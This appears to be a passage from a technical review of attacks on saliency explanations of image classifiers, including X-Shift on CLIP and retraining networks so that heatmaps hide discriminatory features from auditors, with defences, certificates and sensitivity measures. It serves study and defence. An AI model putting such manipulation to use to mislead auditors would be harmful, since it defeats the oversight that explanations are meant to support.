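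In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations. They describe averaging over images as the most natural way to combine similarity scores, but some studies report the worst case instead.

### How closely the maps matched

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the perturbed images closely resembled the originals, both on all three measures and by eye. The attack minimises the squared error directly, so a low error mainly shows that the search worked. Structural similarity and correlation are more independent checks.

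The charts don't show how similar each original map was to its target before the attack. Two unrelated photographs can have similar maps, for example because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. In the eight-pixel example, the original map has a correlation of 0.64 with the spread map and −0.33 with the shifted map. An attacker who chose the spread map as a target could report a correlation of 0.64 without changing anything.

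Some individual examples can't be explained this way. In one, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", and the words appeared in the explanation, a result no photograph would produce by chance.

The attack also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, with similar scores, but those tests used only the gradient method. A test on the small images of CIFAR-10 used only LRP. The evidence therefore covers six methods on one network but only one method on all four networks.

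Sarpong and Commey summarise these experiments and those of Ghorbani and colleagues as showing that a small perturbation can make a map "nearly arbitrary". The experiments with random targets support this for the methods and networks tested. Sarpong and Commey also write that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large. This is impossible for the normalised maps in both studies, because two maps without negative scores that each sum to one are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart. They also list Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a convolutional layer by their gradients, among the attacked methods, but neither study attacked it.

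### X-Shift and the heatmaps of CLIP

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) extends targeted attacks to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP converts an image and a text into vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. It labels an image by choosing the text with the highest score. To make a heatmap, a program compares the text with each patch of the image instead of the whole image.

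The X-Shift attack uses a text chosen by the attacker to set the target explanation. For a photograph that CLIP labels "bench", the attacker might choose the word "ground". The attack then changes the image so that the patches most similar to "ground" become more similar to it and the other patches become less similar. Other terms in the attack's objective preserve the label and keep the heatmap concentrated. The attacker needs the model's gradients, which anyone can compute because CLIP's weights are public.

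Babadi and Karimipour measure the result by taking the top $k$ patches before and after the attack, and dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. If a share $s$ of the original top patches stays in the top $k$, this overlap equals $s/(2-s)$. An overlap of 0.5 therefore means that two thirds of the top patches stayed. The table gives the range over three versions of CLIP:

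| Dataset | Overlap | Approximate share of top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

The shares are slight overestimates if the overlap varies between images. The predictions hardly changed: no average change in probability exceeded 0.004.

Babadi and Karimipour conclude that X-Shift consistently redirects explanations on all three datasets and that explanations can be "arbitrarily manipulated". The figures for Flickr30k don't support this, since about nine in ten of the most important patches stayed in place on two of the three versions of CLIP. Even on ImageNet, most stayed. They compare X-Shift with attacks on the prediction but not with random noise of the same size, which might also displace one patch in ten.

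The overlap also measures the wrong thing for a targeted attack. It compares the new map with the original, so a low value would show that the map changed but not that it moved towards the target. The study does report the similarity to the target text in a test that removed parts of the objective:

| Objective | Overlap with the original map | Similarity to the target text |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.786 | 0.2406 |
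| Explanation term only | 0.818 | 0.2405 |
| Prediction and patch-margin terms only | 0.724 | 0.2364 |

The similarities are almost equal, and there is no value for the unattacked image to compare them with. The map changed most without the explanation term, although the paper attributes the attack's effect to that term and describes the overlap of 0.818 as the strongest shift. This may be because the patch-margin term also pulls every patch towards the target text. The comparison therefore can't show which part of the objective moves the heatmap.

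X-Shift can have a large effect in individual cases. In one test, with a budget of 4/255, it moved the heatmap of an aeroplane towards "ground" without changing the label. The overlap fell to 0.225, which means that only about 37% of the top patches stayed. Standard attacks on the prediction lowered the overlap further, to between 0.15 and 0.20, but they had 32 times the budget and changed the label.

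### Retraining the network and leaving the input alone

The discriminating lender has a simpler option than perturbing every application, because it controls the network. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, start from a trained network with weights $w_0$ and continue training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

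Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far the explanations are from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attack produces a single network that gives false explanations even for images it was not trained on. There is no perturbation budget because the images don't change, but the attacker has to keep the network's accuracy close to its original level.

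Heo and colleagues tried four versions of $\mathcal{L}_F$:

- The location version compares each map with a mask $m$ that is 1 in a chosen region and 0 elsewhere, and minimises the mean squared difference. Their mask is a frame around the image. It is one seventh of the image wide on each side, so it covers 49% of the area.
- The top-k version adapts the top-k attack, with the top pixels taken from the original network's maps.
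- The centre-of-mass version adapts the mass-centre attack of Ghorbani and colleagues.
- The swap version exchanges the explanations of two labels, $c_1$ and $c_2$. It minimises $\|h_{c_1}(w) - h_{c_2}(w_0)\|^2 + \|h_{c_2}(w) - h_{c_1}(w_0)\|^2$, where $h_c(w)$ is the map for label $c$ in a network with weights $w$.

Only the location and swap versions impose a chosen map. The other two push the explanation away from the original without specifying what it should become.

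For the swap, Heo and colleagues made composite images that contained both African elephants and fire engines in varying positions, and used 1,100 for training and 200 for testing. After a successful swap, the network still recognises an elephant, but the explanation for "elephant" highlights the fire engine.

### How the success rate depends on thresholds

Heo and colleagues report a success rate, the share of test images whose result falls within a set interval. For the location attack, the map's squared difference from the mask must be below 0.2. For the centre-of-mass attack, the centre's horizontal and vertical shifts must add up to at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. For the swap, the new map's rank correlation with the other label's original map must exceed its correlation with its own label's original map by at least 0.5.

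They chose these cut-offs by watching the test loss fall during training and judging when the heatmaps looked fooled, so the success rate depends on their visual judgement. For example, if the scores in a map run from 0 to 1, a map with 0.4 everywhere on the frame and 0.1 everywhere inside it has a squared difference of 0.18 from the mask. It counts as a success, but would be a failure with a cut-off of 0.15.

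The table gives the success rates in per cent when the attack and the test used the same explanation method. Both methods ran on a late layer of the network, which gives coarser maps than running them on the pixels would.

| Attack | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Location | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
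| Top-k | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Swap, elephant | Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
| Swap, elephant | LRP | 94.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Swap, fire engine | Grad-CAM | 70.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
| Swap, fire engine | LRP | 95.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 |

The location attack mostly works. The swap's success depends heavily on the network and the method, and it almost never succeeds on DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues suggest that a strict cut-off is partly responsible for the low success rate there, because some DenseNet121 heatmaps looked meaningfully altered. This is plausible, since a map that has a correlation of 0.6 with the fire engine's map and 0.2 with the elephant's would mislead a viewer, but the difference of 0.4 counts as a failure. A chart of the correlations would have shown how many images came close to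 the cut-off.

The retrained networks lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. Heo and colleagues also measured accuracy on each of the two swapped labels and found little difference from the original networks. The one large exception was the LRP swap on VGG19, which was also the most successful swap. Accuracy on one of the two labels fell from 94% to 78%, or eight more mistakes on that label's 50 test images.

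Retraining might have changed how the network makes its decisions, in which case the new explanations could be accurate. To check, Heo and colleagues altered the parts of each of 10,000 images in order of importance and recorded how quickly the prediction weakened. They tested a DenseNet121 network before and after retraining it with the top-k attack on Grad-CAM. When the order came from the original explanations, the two networks' predictions weakened at almost the same rate. When it came from the new explanations, both networks' predictions weakened more slowly than with a random order. The retrained network apparently still relied on the same parts of the image, but its explanations highlighted other parts. The check covers only one combination of network, attack and explanation method.

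An auditor could sometimes detect the attack by using another explanation method. After the location attack on Grad-CAM in VGG19, the success rate was 89.2% for Grad-CAM but only 5.8% for LRP, so the two methods would disagree about most images. Adding noise to the weights is less useful, since it left the success rates much the same.

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) uses the same kind of training as a stress test for methods based on class activation maps. Its target also highlights the edges of the image. The paper sets the target's entropy at 3.35 bits, equivalent to spreading importance evenly over about ten cells. This matches maps from some networks trained in the ordinary way to attend to relevant regions, so that an evaluator couldn't recognise the false maps by how concentrated they are.

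### Why the weights allow almost any explanation

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why retraining can change explanations so much. Training determines a network's outputs on data like its training data. A gradient also depends on the outputs for nearby inputs that never occur, and training does not determine those outputs.

Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0$, so the bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing a single decision. Adding 1,000 times the expression gives

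$$S = 0.9 \times \text{gender} + 400.1 \times \text{income} - 1000 \times \text{taxes}$$

For a man with an income of 1, the score is 1.0 under both formulas. Under the original formula, gradient × input assigns 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income. Under the new formula, it assigns 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. Gender's share of the total absolute attribution therefore falls from 90% to about 0.1%.

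An auditor could detect this manipulation by testing slightly inconsistent records. If an applicant's recorded taxes are too high by 0.001, the score falls by 1, which is more than the weight of gender, so decisions would change for no good reason.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside an input space with $D$ dimensions, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. For any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives identical outputs everywhere on the surface and has an explanation $\tilde h$ with

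$$\mathrm{MSE}(\tilde h, h^t) \le \frac{d}{D}$$

The outputs on the surface fix the gradient in the $d$ directions along it. The attacker can set the gradient in the other $D - d$ directions to match the target exactly. The proof scales all scores to between −0.5 and 0.5, so each of the $d$ fixed components contributes an error of at most 1, and dividing the total error by $D$ gives the bound. The theorem covers the gradient, gradient × input and one form of LRP.

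If the tissue images varied in only 100 independent directions, the bound would be 100/150,528, or about 0.0007. Whether that is a close match depends on the target. For example, a target with scores of 0.5 on 1% of the inputs and 0 elsewhere has a mean square of 0.0025, so the bound would be about a quarter of that.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but the attacker still has to find it. Anders and colleagues retrained networks on three small-image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10) so that every explanation would show the number 42. The manipulated explanations had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. For FashionMNIST, they also plotted the similarity of the original network's explanations to the target, which was clearly lower. A single retrained network produced manipulated explanations under gradient, gradient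 × input and integrated gradients, so an auditor who compared these three methods would find that they agreed.

As a defence, Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of an explanation that points off the data surface. In the loan example, the honest and manipulated classifiers then have identical explanations. In the image experiments, the explanations became similar again, and retraining networks to manipulate the corrected explanations directly was much less successful. Estimating the surface is difficult. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and they expect it to be computationally demanding and challenging for larger images such as those in ImageNet.

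## Why explanations can change so much, and limits on the change

A small perturbation can change a gradient map a lot only if the gradient turns quickly as the image moves. Ghorbani and colleagues use this to explain why their attacks work. The slope of the score for feature $i$ depends on every feature of the image. If feature $j$ moves by a small amount $\delta_j$, slope $i$ changes by about $H_{ij}\delta_j$, where $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. These second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and adding up the effects of all features gives

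$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

For the earlier two-feature function $S = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, the Hessian is the identity matrix, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by exactly $\delta$. In a linear model, every second derivative is zero, so no perturbation can change the gradient map.

The formula describes the softplus copy of a ReLU network better than the original, whose gradient changes only at the joins between linear pieces. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate such a change with an image near a bend in the decision boundary, where a short step past the bend turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

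### A model with one unit

Ghorbani and colleagues then look for the simplest model that an attacker could exploit. They choose a single unit, $S = g(w^\top x)$, which applies a nonlinear function $g$ to a weighted sum of the inputs. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w^\top x)\,ww^\top$. Dividing the change in slope $i$ by the original slope gives the relative change:

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta$$

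Under a budget of $\epsilon$ per input, $w^\top\delta$ is largest when $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, where it equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that preprocessing and training keep the Euclidean lengths of $x$ and $w$ fixed, so that $g'$ and $g''$ do not depend on the number of inputs. The sum of the absolute weights still does. If $w$ has length one and $d$ equal entries, the sum is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs and 388 for the tissue image. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that explanations become more fragile as the input dimension grows, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for predictions.

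The assumption that $x$ has length one for images of every size weakens this conclusion. Under it, the typical pixel value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a budget set as a fixed fraction of that value shrinks equally fast and cancels the growth. The argument holds only if pixel values keep their scale in larger images and positive and negative weights cancel well enough to keep $w^\top x$ moderate.

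### Why the one-unit map does not move

A more serious problem is that the right-hand side of the formula does not contain $i$. The perturbation multiplies every slope by the same factor, and normalisation removes that factor. This holds exactly, not just to first order. Wherever $g'$ is not zero, the normalised map is

$$I(x)_i = \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

which does not depend on the image. No perturbation can alter the top $k$ features, the ranking or the mass centre. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise their maps precisely to exclude changes in overall scale, so by their own definition the one-unit model is as safe as a linear one.

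An attack needs at least two units with different weight patterns. The gradient is then a mixture of the patterns, and a perturbation can change the proportions. The earlier function $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ has two such units, each of which takes one feature and applies $g(u) = u^2/2$. The table compares it with a single unit with the same $g$ and weights (0.52, 0.48). Both models start at the point (0.52, 0.48). The figures are the author's own calculations.

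| Model | Perturbation | Gradient before | Gradient after | Map before | Map after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | (+0.05, +0.05) | (0.260, 0.240) | (0.286, 0.264) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| Two units | (−0.05, +0.05) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.47, 0.53) |

The single unit's gradient grows by 10% and its map stays where it was. The two-unit model swaps its most important feature.

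The argument about dimension works again with two units. Suppose one unit weights the first half of the inputs equally, the other weights the second half equally, and each weight vector has length one. Let $g$ be softplus with $\beta = 1$ and let both weighted sums start at zero, so each half of the image holds 50% of the importance. An attacker raises the first half by 8/255 and lowers the second half by the same amount. By the author's calculation, the first half's share rises to 77% with 3,072 inputs and to 99.98% with 150,528. In the larger case the score also rises from 1.4 to 8.6, so an attacker who wanted to hold it steady would need other units to compensate.

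Ghorbani and colleagues found that explanations of CIFAR-10 images withstood their attacks better than explanations of ImageNet images, and they attribute this to the lower dimension of CIFAR-10 images. The comparison is weak evidence for that because the networks and measures also differed. They compared the top 100 of 1,024 pixels for CIFAR-10 and the top 1,000 of about 50,000 for ImageNet, so two unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top pixels on CIFAR-10 but only about 2% on ImageNet.

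The paper's parallel argument for influence functions has a similar gap. For one unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to weight $i$ is proportional to $x_i\,g'(w^\top x)$. The paper derives a relative change in this gradient that is again the same for every $i$. Such a change would multiply the influence of every training image by the same factor and leave the ranking intact. The derivation omits a second term, $\delta_i/x_i$, which comes from the change in $x_i$ itself. This term differs between inputs, so it can alter the ranking, but it does not grow with dimension.

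### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

In the one-unit model, the perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ has the largest effect on both the score and the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the score and the gradient change fastest in different directions in a network with a hidden layer, $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j^\top x)$, if the weight vectors $w_j$ are orthogonal. The gradient changes fastest along the weights of a single unit, the one with the largest value of $|v_j\, g''(w_j^\top x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$. The score changes fastest along the gradient, which combines the weights of all the active units. If 100 units contribute equally to the gradient, the two directions are 84 degrees apart.

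They also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, after replacing ReLU with softplus in their network and retraining it, which left its accuracy at 73%. They show the angles in a histogram, whose caption describes the two directions as orthogonal, but give no average. In 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs of directions lie within two degrees of a right angle, so the measurement fits the theory but does not reveal any special structure in the network.

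An attacker doesn't depend on this angle. To first order, only the part of a perturbation along the gradient changes the score. The attacker can subtract that part and still choose among 3,071 other directions.

### Curvature of the surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) turn this observation into a bound. All the images that receive the same output $g(x) = c$ form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If an attacker can turn the gradient a lot by moving a short way along the surface, the surface must bend sharply. Its principal curvatures measure how fast the gradient's direction turns with movement in each direction along the surface.

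Let $h(x) = \nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$ be the gradient scaled to length one. For a softplus network, the theorem bounds the difference between the maps of two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface:

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The explanation changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. The theorem requires the piece of surface in the neighbourhood to be connected and the gradient's length to stay above some positive value $c$.

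The two-feature function can be used to check the bound. Its surfaces of equal output are circles around the origin, and a circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$. Moving from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52) changes which feature is most important but leaves the output the same. The radius is 0.708, so the curvature is 1.41. The path along the circle is 0.0566 long, which gives a bound of 0.080. The actual change is 0.0799.

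The proof first bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times a constant computed from the norms of the weight matrices. The curvature equals the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so it is at most this bound divided by $c$. The division matters because the gradient is short where the network has levelled off, and even modest second derivatives can then turn it quickly. Finally, the proof adds up how much the gradient turns along the path.

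The path along the surface between two images can also be much longer than the straight line between them. If the surface folds back on itself, two nearly identical images can be far apart along it, and the theorem then allows their explanations to differ drastically.

The second half of the bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. Two maps of length one are never more than 2 apart, so the bound gives no information once $\beta C d_g$ exceeds 2. The constant contains products of weight norms over all layers. For a network with ten layers, each with a norm of 10, it exceeds $10^{20}$ before division by $c$. Entries of size 0.02 are enough to give a 512 by 512 matrix a norm of about 10.

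Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar product bound in an appendix and call it suggestive, since such bounds are rarely tight. Their derivation also assumes that the maximum rate of change of a product of two functions is the product of their maximum rates, which is false in general. For example, $x$ has a maximum rate of 1, but $x \cdot x$ has no maximum rate. Both results are useful only qualitatively, in that they identify sharp bends as a cause of fragility and suggest that smoothing them should help.

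### What smoothing achieves

A smaller $\beta$ lowers the bound because it rounds off ReLU's corners, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose keeping the ReLU network for predictions but computing its explanations on a softplus copy with a $\beta$ of around 1, well below the values their attack uses.

For the earlier function $S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5) + x_2$, the share of the importance given to $x_1$ jumps from 0 to 67% as $x_1$ moves from 0.49 to 0.51. If softplus with $\beta = 1$ replaces ReLU, the share only moves from 49.9% to 50.1%. The most important feature still switches from $x_2$ to $x_1$, so an evaluator who reported top-1 intersection would see no benefit from smoothing.

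SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a network with one layer, averaging over a suitable noise distribution gives the same result as softplus. For deeper networks they observe only that the maps look similar. The softplus copy needs a single forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50 in total.

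They first tested smoothing on the images from their targeted attacks. As they lowered $\beta$, the explanations of the manipulated images came to resemble the original maps again instead of the targets. This worked for all six explanation methods. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 such attacks, with $\beta = 0.8$ for the softplus copy. The smoothed maps ended further from their targets than unsmoothed maps did, by squared error, structural similarity and correlation, even though the changes to the images were at least as visible. Smoothing therefore made the attack harder but did not rule it out.

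The size of the benefit is uncertain because the attacks differed. For most explanation methods, the attack on the softplus copy ran for 500 steps or fewer, compared with 1,500 for the original maps, and its steps were often smaller. A smoother function may need fewer steps, but a longer search might have come closer to the targets. An attack that misses its target may also still have changed the map.

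Smoothing also changes what the map describes, because the slopes belong to the smoothed copy, not to the network that made the prediction. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues instead train the network to have less curvature. Chen and colleagues train the network to widen the gaps between importance scores rather than to reduce curvature, so that reordering the scores takes a larger change.

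### Three estimates of the worst case

The curvature theorem limits the change in principle, but an evaluator needs a number for a particular image. An attack, random sampling and a certificate can each supply one, and the results have different meanings:

| Estimate | Largest change within a fixed budget | Smallest budget that changes the top $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | At least the change found | At most the budget used |
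| Random sampling | At least the change found, usually less than an attack finds | At most the budget used, usually a looser limit |
| Certificate | At most the certified change | At least the certified budget |

Sampling is usually weaker because a random perturbation rarely points in the harmful direction. Suppose the tissue image's map responded to only one direction, with equal weight on all 150,528 inputs. An attacker who changed every input by $\epsilon$ with the right sign would move the image $388\epsilon$ in that direction. The best of ten random-sign perturbations would typically move it about $2\epsilon$, or 0.5% as far. Real networks respond to many directions, so noise changes their maps more than this example suggests, but the attack on influence functions still changed the ranking far more than noise did.

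Random sampling can also find a larger change than an attack. On a ReLU network, an attack that uses ordinary gradients stays at the original image, whereas random noise may cross a join between the network's linear pieces and reveal a change. An evaluator can run both and keep the larger result, since both give lower bounds on the maximum change.

### Maximum and average sensitivity

The standard sampled measure comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. For an explanation $\Phi$ and a radius $r$, the maximum sensitivity is

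$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|$$

Maximum sensitivity is the attacker's problem with a distance as the change function and no condition on the label. Yeh and colleagues estimate it by drawing random points and reporting the largest change among them, which can be smaller than the maximum in the formula. Average sensitivity uses the mean change over the sampled points instead.

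They prefer maximum sensitivity to the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. The constant can be infinite for the gradient of a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps where the network's linear pieces meet. Maximum sensitivity stays finite if the scores are bounded, and it is at most $r$ times the constant. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) accordingly describes sampled sensitivity as a lower bound on the constant. The paper also adapts the measure to sets of top features, where a score of zero means that the set never changed.

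Sampling is still common. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, approximates the maximum by adding uniform noise to each type of input. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, draw ten perturbations with entries between −0.02 and 0.02 and note that the result is not an exact worst-case bound. They also scale each map to length one and divide its change by the length of the perturbation. For integrated gradients on the image classifier ResNet-18, their median is 0.083. A typical perturbation has a length of about 4.5, so the map moved by roughly 0.37 out of a possible 2. *DocXEval* does not divide the change by the perturbation's length, so values of "maximum sensitivity" from the two studies are not comparable.

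A low score does not make an explanation good. A map that is the same for every image has a sensitivity of zero and explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues therefore pair sensitivity with infidelity, which tests whether the scores predict how the output responds to larger changes $I$ in the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(I^\top \Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\right]$$

With this pair they could check whether smoothing buys stability at the cost of accuracy. The table gives their results for the gradient multiplied by the image, before and after applying SmoothGrad:

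| Dataset | Maximum sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Infidelity fell slightly or moderately in each case, which partly answers the worry that a smoothed map describes a different function. Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both measures on all datasets, but for this method the sensitivity on CIFAR-10 did not change. The sensitivities were also estimated by sampling, so they don't show how much the smoothed maps would change under attack.

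### A test of the sensitivity measures

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested maximum and average sensitivity in two cases where they believed they knew the right answer. In the first, they trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of simple shapes and computed its explanations from the rules it applied. Both sensitivities were 0.000, as they expected. In the second, they replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise and the predictions with uniform noise. They expected a value of 1.0 for such unstable explanations, but the maximum sensitivity was 0.011 and the average 0.010. They conclude that the measures are unreliable.

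The second result, 0.011, is hard to reconcile with the definition. The measure can exceed 1. If the program draws new Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each explanation, even a single-pixel map would change by 1.13 on average, and a map with $d$ pixels would change by about $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 45 for 1,000 pixels. The low value suggests that the software rescaled the result or reused the same noise.

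Another cause, according to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, is that the measures count only perturbations that barely change the prediction. However, the formulas they print restrict the distance between inputs and include no condition on predictions. Their test is therefore better evidence of a fault in one implementation than of a fault in the measures. Evaluators can still usefully run the test, because software that gives random explanations a near-perfect score can't support a claim of stability.

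The decision-tree test is easier to pass than it looks, because even a constant explanation would score zero. Zero may also be the wrong score, since a tree's exact explanation changes whenever a perturbation pushes a pixel across one of the tree's thresholds. This tree had 64,337 nodes, and random samples may have missed those changes.

### A certificate for the top k

Gu and colleagues approach the worst case from the other side. Their method, CORGI, finds a budget within which no perturbation can change the set of top $k$ pixels in a class activation map. Each pixel of such a map is a weighted sum of filter outputs from the last convolutional layer, $I_i = \sum_m w_m f^m_i$. CORGI works in three steps:

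1. An existing tool, CNN-Cert, computes a lower and an upper limit for every filter output, valid for all images within a budget $\delta$.
2. CORGI combines these limits into a range $[L_i, U_i]$ for each map pixel. For the lower end, it takes the lower limit of filters with positive weights and the upper limit of filters with negative weights. For the upper end, it does the reverse.
3. It compares the smallest $L_i$ among the original top $k$ with the largest $U_i$ among the rest. If the first is at least as large as the second, no outside pixel can overtake a top pixel.

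A binary search repeats these steps to find the largest budget that passes. For example, suppose four pixels have scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and $k = 2$. If each score can move by at most 0.8, the second pixel stays at or above 3.2 and the third stays at or below 2.8, so the top two are safe. If each can move by up to 1.2, the lower bound for the second pixel is 2.8 and the upper bound for the third is 3.2, so the test fails. This failure does not show that the explanation is fragile, because a single perturbation might be unable to lower one score and raise the other by the full amount.

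The looser test lets the original top $k$ pixels fall anywhere in a longer list of $k_2$ pixels. The smallest $L_i$ among the original top $k$ only has to match the $(k_2 - k + 1)$-th largest $U_i$ among the rest. In the paper's example, raising $k_2$ slightly above $k$ increased the certified budget considerably, but further increases had less effect.

Gu and colleagues compared the certificate with the top-k attack on 100 images from each of two classes of traffic sign. The smallest harmful budget lies between the certified budget and the one the attack needed. The median ratio of the attack's budget to the certified one was 4.7 for "priority road" signs and 5.0 for "no entry" signs, leaving out nine images with a ratio of 20 or more, eight of them "no entry" signs. Both budgets grew with the gap between the scores in places $k$ and $k+1$, so an evaluator who sets $k$ just before a large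 drop in the scores will find a more stable top $k$.

The guarantee is strict but covers only very small changes to the image. For one "no entry" sign with $k = 15$, the certified budget was 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a quarter of one grey level, and any two different images stored with whole-number grey levels differ by more than that. The certificate also covers only the map, so to guarantee the label as well, an evaluator has to take the smaller of this budget and a certified budget for the prediction.

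The network in these tests had four convolutional layers and took images of 48 by 48 pixels, and each certificate took about a minute. Gu and colleagues say the method does not yet scale to the larger networks and images used in self-driving cars, and it does not cover integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM. They also derive a certificate that divides the gap between two pixels' scores by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can close that gap. They did not test this certificate because current estimates of the rate are either very loose or very slow to compute.

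## Measures of similarity and what the first evaluation found

Gu and colleagues' certificate guarantees that the same $k$ pixels remain the most important, but their order could change, or most of their importance could shift to the rest of the image. Detecting such changes requires other similarity measures. Ghorbani and colleagues used top-k intersection and Spearman's rank correlation in their main results, and added the displacement of the centre of mass in an appendix. Many later studies report Kendall's rank correlation.

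### Top-k intersection

Let $B$ be the set of the $k$ most important pixels before the perturbation and $B'$ the same set afterwards. Top-k intersection is the share of pixels that appear in both:

$$\frac{|B \cap B'|}{k}$$

The result runs from 0 to 1. Two unrelated maps of $n$ pixels have an average intersection of $k/n$, so whether an overlap of 10% is better than chance depends on the choice of $k$.

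A pixel that drops from place 1,000 to place 1,001 lowers the top-1,000 intersection as much as one that drops from first place to last. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the pixels' importance scores, where in the image the new top pixels lie, or how the top pixels rank among themselves. *Rank-biased overlap* takes this ranking into account by giving more weight to the first places in the list. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a study of how much repeated explanations of the same prediction differ, uses it for that reason.

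### Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations

Spearman's correlation compares each feature's place in the two maps. If feature $i$ has rank $r_i$ before the perturbation and $r'_i$ afterwards, and no two features are tied, then for $d$ features

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Kendall's correlation compares the order of every pair of features. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, write it for two maps $I$ and $I'$ as

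$$\tau = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}(I_i - I_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(I'_i - I'_j)$$

Each pair in the same order adds one to the sum and each reversed pair subtracts one. Both correlations are 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so a few large changes in rank count heavily, whereas Kendall's counts every pair of features whose order is reversed equally. With five features, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80. Moving the top feature to last place gives a Spearman correlation of 0.00 and a Kendall correlation of 0.20. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly uses Kendall's correlation for individual explanations, where single swaps matter, and Spearman's for overall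 trends.

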